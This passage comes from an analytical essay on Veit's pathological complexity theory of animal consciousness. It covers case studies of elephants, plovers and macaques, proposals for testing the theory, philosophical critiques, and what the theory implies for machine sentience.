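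Özlem Yilmaz, who holds doctorates in plant biology and philosophy, objects to this part of the theory because it groups plants with the animals that have the "least consciousness". Yilmaz notes that plants have no neurons and does not argue that they are conscious, but suggests they may have an undiscovered capacity of their own, a plant version of consciousness. Veit replies that consciousness, cognition and agency all come in degrees, so some organisms can have less of them than others. This answers the objection to ranking. Yilmaz's suggestion of an undiscovered capacity is too vague to test.

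Yilmaz also proposes adding stress to Veit's framework, because it is closely tied to life-history trade-offs. Veit objects that researchers do not agree on a definition. If stress means any disturbance of an organism's internal balance, almost every biological process is a response to stress. He suggests defining it instead as a challenge to the organism's life-history strategy, which would make it a form of pathological complexity.

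In the same reply, Veit accepts that plants may face high pathological complexity and still have no use for consciousness, because their activities do not compete as an animal's actions do. A bacterium's actions do compete, since it cannot swim in two directions at once, so to exclude single cells he has to rely on his claim that feeling became worthwhile only after complexity had risen steeply. This is plausible, but it implies a threshold somewhere between bacteria and Cambrian animals, and nobody can locate it without a way to measure complexity.

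### Elephants, plovers and macaques

Researchers have since applied the thesis to species they know well. Veit invited commentaries for a special issue of the journal *Adaptive Behavior*, and three of these are case studies, all sympathetic to the thesis.

Don Ross, an economist and philosopher, argues that African savanna elephants may be as informative a comparison for humans as the great apes are, because elephants and early humans evolved in similar African landscapes with changing climates. Elephants have to sustain huge bodies and brains that use a lot of energy on poor food, which they spend 60 to 80 per cent of the day gathering, and they must remember where to find scattered food and water. The field data are unusually good. By 2001, researchers at Amboseli in Kenya had followed more than 1,700 individuals over 28 years. Ross also hopes that machine learning will decode the elephants'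 low rumbles. If it does, and elephants turn out to use the rumbles to describe what they remember or feel, researchers would have a kind of evidence that they lack for other wild animals.

Veit uses Ross's commentary to draw a speculative profile of elephants beside one of humans. He rates elephants higher for smell, touch and the experience of time, and humans higher for vision and selfhood. He puts humans slightly ahead on evaluation because money has made human choices more complex. But he adds that people may rely less on feeling because they can keep records and calculate, in which case elephants might be ahead. So even when Veit knows a great deal about an animal's life, his theory does not determine whether its score should be higher or lower. He also says that elephants are in many ways more conscious than humans, although the five dimensions provide no overall ranking.

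Carolyn Ristau, who worked with Griffin, applied the thesis to piping plovers, small shorebirds that nest on the sand. A plover may lure a predator away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. To test whether this was a fixed reflex, Ristau had people walk towards nests while observers recorded what the birds did. All 13 times a plover flew to a new position, it moved closer to the intruder, which would be odd if it were trying to escape. When the person did not follow, the birds broke off and approached again in over half the cases, and in almost a third they displayed more intensely. They never approached again when the person was following. In another experiment, plovers stayed off the nest longer after someone walked past looking towards the dunes, where the nests were, than after someone walked past looking out to sea.

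The plovers clearly watched the intruders and adjusted to them. Ristau concludes that they want to lead intruders away and that they consciously control their actions. The first conclusion is reasonable if wanting means pursuing a goal flexibly. Supporting the second would take a reason to think that such control requires experience, which the experiments were not designed to provide.

Anindya Sinha, who has watched wild bonnet macaques in India for more than three decades, studied what happens when a high-ranking female approaches two others who are grooming. Usually the lower-ranking of the two leaves. Sometimes the higher-ranking one leaves instead, more often when her partner is popular with the rest of the group. Sinha infers that the macaques know their own rank and consider how attractive others are as companions, and regards this as an early form of self-awareness.

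Veit generalizes from these observations, predicting that animals should evolve reflective self-awareness where they must keep track of several minds at once, where the best move depends on their own social position, and where mistakes have serious consequences. Sinha is more hesitant, and admits to not yet understanding how to express the macaques' decisions in terms of Veit's account of consciousness.

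Thinking about life histories helped all three writers organise what they knew and ask new questions. But Ristau and Sinha had made their main observations decades before Veit published his thesis, and all three wrote about animals they already knew to behave in complex ways. To test the thesis, researchers would have to make predictions in advance and include animals whose lives look simple.

### How the thesis could be tested

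Such a test needs a complexity score for each species. The 2022 article does not go into the mathematics. In *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025), Veit, Samuel Gascoigne and Roberto Salguero-Gómez propose measuring an organism's complexity through its schedule of survival and reproduction. They leave the exact measure and a comparison across species for future work. Veit says their preferred approach uses projection matrices, tables of rates from which biologists calculate how a population will change.

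A simple invented example shows how these work. Suppose a biologist divides a bird population into young and adults, and finds that 40 per cent of the young and 80 per cent of the adults survive each year. Each adult also adds, on average, half a young bird to the next year's count. Then:

young next year = 0.5 × adults now

adults next year = 0.4 × young now + 0.8 × adults now

A population of 10 young and 20 adults will have the same numbers a year later. This model has three rates. If the biologist divides the adults into three age groups, each with its own survival and breeding rates, the model has seven rates, although the birds are the same. Counting parameters would therefore favor species that biologists have studied in more detail. Using the same number of stages for every species would reduce this problem, but it could hide real differences between their lives.

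A second difficulty is that a matrix records how many animals survive and breed but not what choices they faced. Two species with identical rates could have very different numbers of possible actions, and a tree that passes through many stages of growth could score higher than a fly. These matrices may therefore miss the part of complexity that matters most to Veit's theory. The models of behaviour he discusses would come closer to capturing it, but they are much harder to build for a whole life.

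The comparison across species has not yet appeared. In his reply to the three case studies, Veit mentions that researchers have already built projection matrices for elephants, but he does not calculate a complexity score from them or give one for any other animal.

In his thesis, Veit says that his view would face an empirical challenge if researchers found animals with sensory experience but no evaluative experience at all, rather than just less rich feelings. This test would be hard to apply because Veit also holds that sensory processing is felt only when it feeds into evaluation. Suppose researchers found a fly that sees in great detail but never weighs one need against another. Godfrey-Smith could call it a counterexample, but Veit could reply that the fly sees unconsciously. To settle the matter, they would need a sign of conscious vision that does not depend on evaluation, and the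 best candidates, such as tests based on blindsight, come from research on humans.

Comparing complexity scores with consciousness across species raises the same problem. Researchers would first need to decide which animals are conscious. If they used flexible behaviour as their guide, they would almost certainly find the correlation Veit expects, because flexible behaviour is part of what makes a life history complex. Ristau worried that it would be hard to tell when a species has no consciousness at all. Veit agrees that this is a significant problem and hopes to make progress by comparing the life histories of modern and Cambrian animals. This comparison might show which modern animals have lives as complex as those of Cambrian animals, but he would still have to assume that the Cambrian animals felt something.

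Part of the thesis can be tested without circular reasoning. One research group could rank a set of species by life-history complexity and publish the ranking. A second group could then test which of those species trade one need against another, as the bumblebees did with heat and sugar. If animals with simple life histories made these trade-offs just as well as animals with complex ones, Veit would have little reason to think that complexity drove the evolution of a common currency. If the ranking predicted which species made them, he would have good evidence for that link, but he would still need a separate argument that the currency is felt.

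## Critics of the method and the metaphysics, and what follows for machines

Reviewers have mostly been friendly to the book, but Veit helped bring many of them together. *Adaptive Behavior* published nine commentaries in two issues, the first in June 2025 and the second in 2026. Veit wrote the introductions to both, solicited Yilmaz's commentary and was the handling editor for Frankish's. Frankish and Ristau had already praised the book on its cover. The commentaries are therefore a poor guide to how widely philosophers and biologists accept the theory, though several contain serious objections.

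The animal welfare scientist Matteo Chincarini asked for closer ties between research on consciousness and research on welfare. Veit agreed, and said he had not made the link explicit in the book because he did not want readers to think concern for animals had biased him. In a separate symposium in *Philosophia*, Pober, Fischer and Barrett focused on whether evaluation has to be felt.

### Whether evolutionary evidence can identify experience

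Veit had expected more philosophers to question the bottom-up approach itself. De Weerd did so in his commentary, *As Above, So Below?* (2025). He agrees with Veit that researchers have neglected evolution, and that they should study what animals experience as well as whether they experience anything. But he thinks that scientists first need a way to tell conscious from unconscious processing, and that experiments on people provide one.

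In binocular rivalry, for example, researchers show a different picture to each eye, perhaps a house to one and a face to the other. The person sees the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again, although neither picture changes. Researchers can then look for brain activity that changes with the experience. They need only assume that people's reports depend partly on what they consciously see.

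Researchers cannot run such an experiment on extinct animals. De Weerd would start from human reports, look for abilities that go with them, and work backwards towards simpler forms of consciousness.

Veit calls this an attack on a straw man. Biologists who explain how the eye evolved use everything they know about human eyes, and nobody thinks this makes their explanation less Darwinian. A researcher working from the bottom up can also use binocular rivalry, along with fossils and the lives of ancestral animals. Veit adds that evidence from humans becomes less reliable for species less closely related to us, which de Weerd concedes in a footnote. Veit concludes that researchers working from the top down have no special tools and refuse to use some that would help them.

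This is a good answer to the charge that Veit is inconsistent in citing human experiments. But it does not show how evolutionary evidence could separate felt from unfelt evaluation, and the comparison with eyes is misleading. A biologist can establish that a scallop has eyes by studying how they form images, without knowing what the scallop experiences. Researchers have no such physical test for experience, and the nearest substitutes rely on human reports. If Veit uses those substitutes, he accepts de Weerd's main point.

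Veit also claims more than his reply supports. He rejects the demand for evidence independent of the human case, yet maintains in the same article that evolution provides independent evidence about the function and origin of consciousness. Evolution could provide such evidence in a limited way, but only after human experiments had linked feeling to a particular task. If experiments showed that people can weigh certain kinds of options only when they feel something about them, palaeontologists could help date the origin of feeling by finding out when animals first faced such options.

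The remaining disagreement is about which evidence should count for more. If an insect traded off heat against sugar but failed at trace conditioning, a researcher who trusts tests based on humans would count the failure against its being conscious. Veit could reply that the ability to connect events across time is a later addition, so the failure means little. He is right that researchers who use such tests may mistake what is special about human consciousness for what all consciousness requires. But he avoids this mistake by assuming that evaluation came first, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

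### One science or many

Kittel (2024), in *We don't need a Science of Animal Consciousness*, doubts that anyone can yet establish which dimension of experience came first. Veit rejects the experience of self as a starting point partly because he finds it far-fetched that corals and sponges have a concept of themselves. Kittel replies that a basic point of view requires no concepts, and that nothing can be good or bad for an animal without one. Kittel concludes only that intuition can support either order, not that the self came first.

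Kittel attributes the stalemate to a vicious circle. Researchers need precise concepts to test whether a slug feels pain, some simpler kind of badness or nothing, but they need clearer evidence from animals like slugs to make those concepts precise. Kittel therefore treats Veit's account as a conceptual framework that scientists might one day turn into testable theories. On this view, Veit did not derive the profiles in chapter 5 from his theory, so they are a convenient way to display what biologists already believe about each animal.

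Veit compares consciousness to movement, a general term for many different behaviours. Kittel replies that flying, swimming and the movement of bacteria towards light have so little in common that there is no science of movement in general. The title of Kittel's article refers to this argument. If consciousness is equally varied, researchers may need many sciences of it. Knowledge of human consciousness might then help little in studying slugs, just as knowledge of feathers helps little in studying how seals move. This would be awkward for Veit, who stresses the continuity between humans and other animals.

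The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because physiologists do compare how much energy running, swimming and flying animals use to cover the same distance, and Veit could use the common currency to unify the study of consciousness in a similar way. But this works only if every conscious animal has the currency, and Veit allows that some insects may have lost it. Kittel, like Meertens, considers this a serious weakness, because Veit could explain away almost any animal that doesn't fit his theory in the same way. Kittel still values the flexibility of Veit's framework because it discourages researchers from forcing other animals into categories designed for humans.

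The philosopher Carl Sachs questions Veit's treatment of autopoiesis, the theory that living things are systems that continually produce and maintain themselves. Sachs distinguishes an early version of the theory, which concerns life and cognition, from a later one that attributes sentience to all life. He says the early version need not compete with Veit's theory. Veit agrees, but rejects the later version.

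### What a feeling is

Frankish agrees with Veit that evaluation is central to consciousness, but objects to how Veit describes its effect on behaviour. Veit calls valence "a commanding sensation" and writes that things have to feel a certain way to be functional. Frankish sees in these phrases a picture that goes back to Descartes, in which experiences have private, intrinsic qualities (qualia) that an inner self observes. Dennett mocked this picture as the Cartesian Theatre. Frankish calls Veit's version a Cartesian bureau de change, an inner exchange office where the animal feels the value of each option and reacts to it.

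Frankish argues that no evolutionary theory could explain qualia of this kind. Natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects what the animal does. Scientists can in principle detect any trait that does so and describe it by its effects. A quality that could not be described this way would have no effect on behaviour, so selection could not favour it. Reducing the mystery to a single scale of good and bad does not help, because one such quality is as hard to explain as many. Frankish wants Veit to say outright that feelings are functional states and to stop using the word "qualia".

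Veit replies that a bad feeling simply is a state of the system that controls the animal, and that feelings are what being such a system is like from the inside. He keeps the word "qualia" because scientists often keep a word while changing its meaning, as they did with "energy". He has called himself an illusionist elsewhere, but usually avoids the label because people misunderstand it.

The reply removes most of the disagreement but leaves an inconsistency. Veit also says that his thesis is compatible in principle with dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct, but it cannot be compatible with every kind of dualism. Huxley held that the brain produces experience, which has no effects of its own. If he was right, experience could not have helped animals choose, so it cannot have evolved for that reason.

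Veit gives the metaphysics of consciousness a single paragraph in the book, where he proposes "something like a hybrid materialist-functionalist identity thesis". This combines two theories. According to functionalism, a state is pain if it is caused by injury and makes the animal protect itself and avoid the cause. Anything that did the same job would be pain, whatever it was made of, just as anything that keeps time is a clock. According to the identity theory, pain is a particular physical process, just as water is H2O and a liquid that only looked and tasted like it would not be water.

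Veit identifies the origin of consciousness with the origin of valence systems in multicellular animals. His theory is a hybrid because he describes these systems by the job they do, as a functionalist would, but ties experience to the animals that have them. Frankish asks why the material should matter. He argues that even if only certain neural mechanisms could do the job, the job would still define the feeling, and functionalism would be true in a broad sense. Veit thinks it is too early to choose between function and material, and hopes that combining the two theories will answer objections better than either alone.

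Veit has not explained how the two halves of his hybrid view fit together, and his views on animals limit his options. He agrees with Suzuki that the periaqueductal grey is central to evaluation in vertebrates. If feeling were identical with activity in that region, octopuses could feel nothing, because they lack it. Veit avoids this result by allowing that very different brains could support consciousness, but philosophers usually treat that possibility as an argument for functionalism. The more kinds of brain he accepts as capable of consciousness, the less the material half contributes, unless "material" means something as broad as living tissue.

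### What Veit has said about machines

Veit says very little about machines in the book. In the preface, he lists robots alongside bush fires, plants, bacteria and stars as things without conscious experience, but adds "or so most take for granted". He is describing a common opinion and doesn't argue for it there.

To support his view that evaluation is the core of consciousness, Veit also cites studies by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery of what people without philosophical training believe about minds. As Kittel reads the results, people are more reluctant to attribute feelings to a robot than perception. Kittel replies that people may regard perception as easier to achieve, which could make it the more basic of the two. The studies are evidence about people's concepts and cannot settle whether any robot perceives or feels.

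Since the book came out, Veit has said that robots helped inspire it. In his introduction to the commentaries, he writes that researchers in AI and robotics had long known how hard it is to select and control actions efficiently, whereas other writers on the origin of consciousness had started with animals that could already do this, so they overlooked the problem he thinks feeling solved. He has a point about the difficulty, but the same research could count against him, because robots that chose well among many actions and felt nothing would show that the problem has another solution.

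In his December 2025 reply, Veit argues that consciousness has a biological function and writes that it is "so far only found in living systems". The phrase "so far" leaves open the possibility that machines could be conscious.

Veit was more direct in an interview for the *Sentientism* podcast when the book launched. He thought it "entirely possible" to build sentient robots, but said they would need a hedonic common currency. He also thought an animal-like body would be integral to giving a machine animal-like experiences. Other artificial minds might be so unlike ours that the same concepts hardly apply, though they might still deserve moral protection.

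Veit doubted that experience would add anything to the tasks people usually want AI to do. Animals need quick answers to avoid being killed, he argued, whereas engineers design AI systems to find the best answer however long it takes. This contrast is too sharp, because a self-driving car also has to brake in time, even if it hasn't found the best answer.

Veit also said in the interview that similar mechanisms could in principle do a similar job without sentience, which is hard to reconcile with his reply to Frankish. If a feeling is identical with a control state, any machine in that state must have the feeling. Veit can hold both views only if the "similar" mechanisms differ from an animal's in some way that matters, and he has not said what the difference is.

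Browning and Veit make a more detailed proposal, on introspection (a mind's access to its own states), in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs* (2023). They acknowledge that the framework of pathological complexity seems not to apply to machines, which have no fitness. But they answer that machines are also products of design, and that people usually know what a machine is for. A researcher can therefore ask what kinds of introspection would be worth having, given that purpose.

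Browning and Veit give the example of a care robot. Social communication is one of many goals that serve a human's fitness, but it could be the robot's ultimate goal. Such a robot would plausibly need access to its own states to understand the people around it, so its introspection might resemble ours. An AI that has to withstand external attacks might do better with many separate introspective processes. They also warn that a machine could match humans on a test of introspection while working quite differently.

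They see it as an advantage that people understand how computers process information much better than they understand brains. This is true of a program whose steps an engineer wrote, but less true of a neural network, which engineers train towards a goal without specifying how to reach it.

None of this bears directly on whether machines feel. Browning and Veit intend the framework to cover cognitive abilities "whether or not they are phenomenal", that is, whether or not experience accompanies them. A laptop monitors its battery and reports the charge, but hardly anyone thinks this gives it experiences.

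### What the theory would imply

Veit has not worked out in detail when a machine would feel something, so the implications that follow are inferences from his views.

A warehouse robot might have to choose between recharging, delivering a parcel and stopping for a person in its path. It scores each option based on its battery level, the deadline and the risk of a collision, then does whatever scores highest. If a feeling is any state that compares different kinds of options on one scale and guides the whole body, this robot has feelings. Most people would find that definition too loose. Veit could tighten it by requiring that many control systems share the scores, or that the body have far more possible movements, but a more elaborate robot could meet those conditions too.

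The functionalist half of the hybrid therefore implies that a machine could feel. But we can't use it to identify such a machine until somebody describes the function in enough detail, and Veit is unsure which functional equivalents would be sufficient even in other animals. Learning from reward would not be enough. Engineers train many AI systems with versions of the reward-learning rule that Pober discusses, and if much of this learning is unconscious in people, finding it in a machine is not evidence that the machine feels.

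The materialist half of Veit's view, by contrast, counts against machine consciousness. If experience is identical with the valence systems of multicellular animals, no silicon computer has experience, however well it behaves. Even a perfect simulation of an octopus's brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. A machine built partly from living neurons might be an exception. The book's reference to multicellular animals fits this materialist reading better, while Veit's remarks in the interview fit functionalism better.

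A pathological complexity score cannot be calculated for a robot in the way Veit proposes for organisms, because the parameters and constraints he would count all bear on fitness, and a warehouse robot does not reproduce. Replacing fitness with the designer's goal would produce a misleading score. Software that schedules an airline's flights may handle thousands of variables and constraints, so it would score far higher than a slug, but nobody would infer that it was more likely to feel pain.

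A better measure would still not settle whether Veit's argument extends to machines. Veit believes feeling was the easiest solution for evolution to reach, but engineers do not have to use the same one. Even if he is right about animals, that gives no reason to expect feeling in a machine that faces equally hard choices.

The evidence on both sides of the dispute with de Weerd is also weaker when applied to machines. A chatbot has learned from human writing how people describe pain, so it could describe it without feeling any, and researchers cannot treat its reports as they treat a person's. Those who reason from evolution can appeal to common ancestry when they compare a bee with a human, but a computer shares no ancestor with either. To apply Veit's theory to a machine, researchers would first have to find out what distinguishes felt from unfelt evaluation in animals, then look for the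 same difference in the machine.
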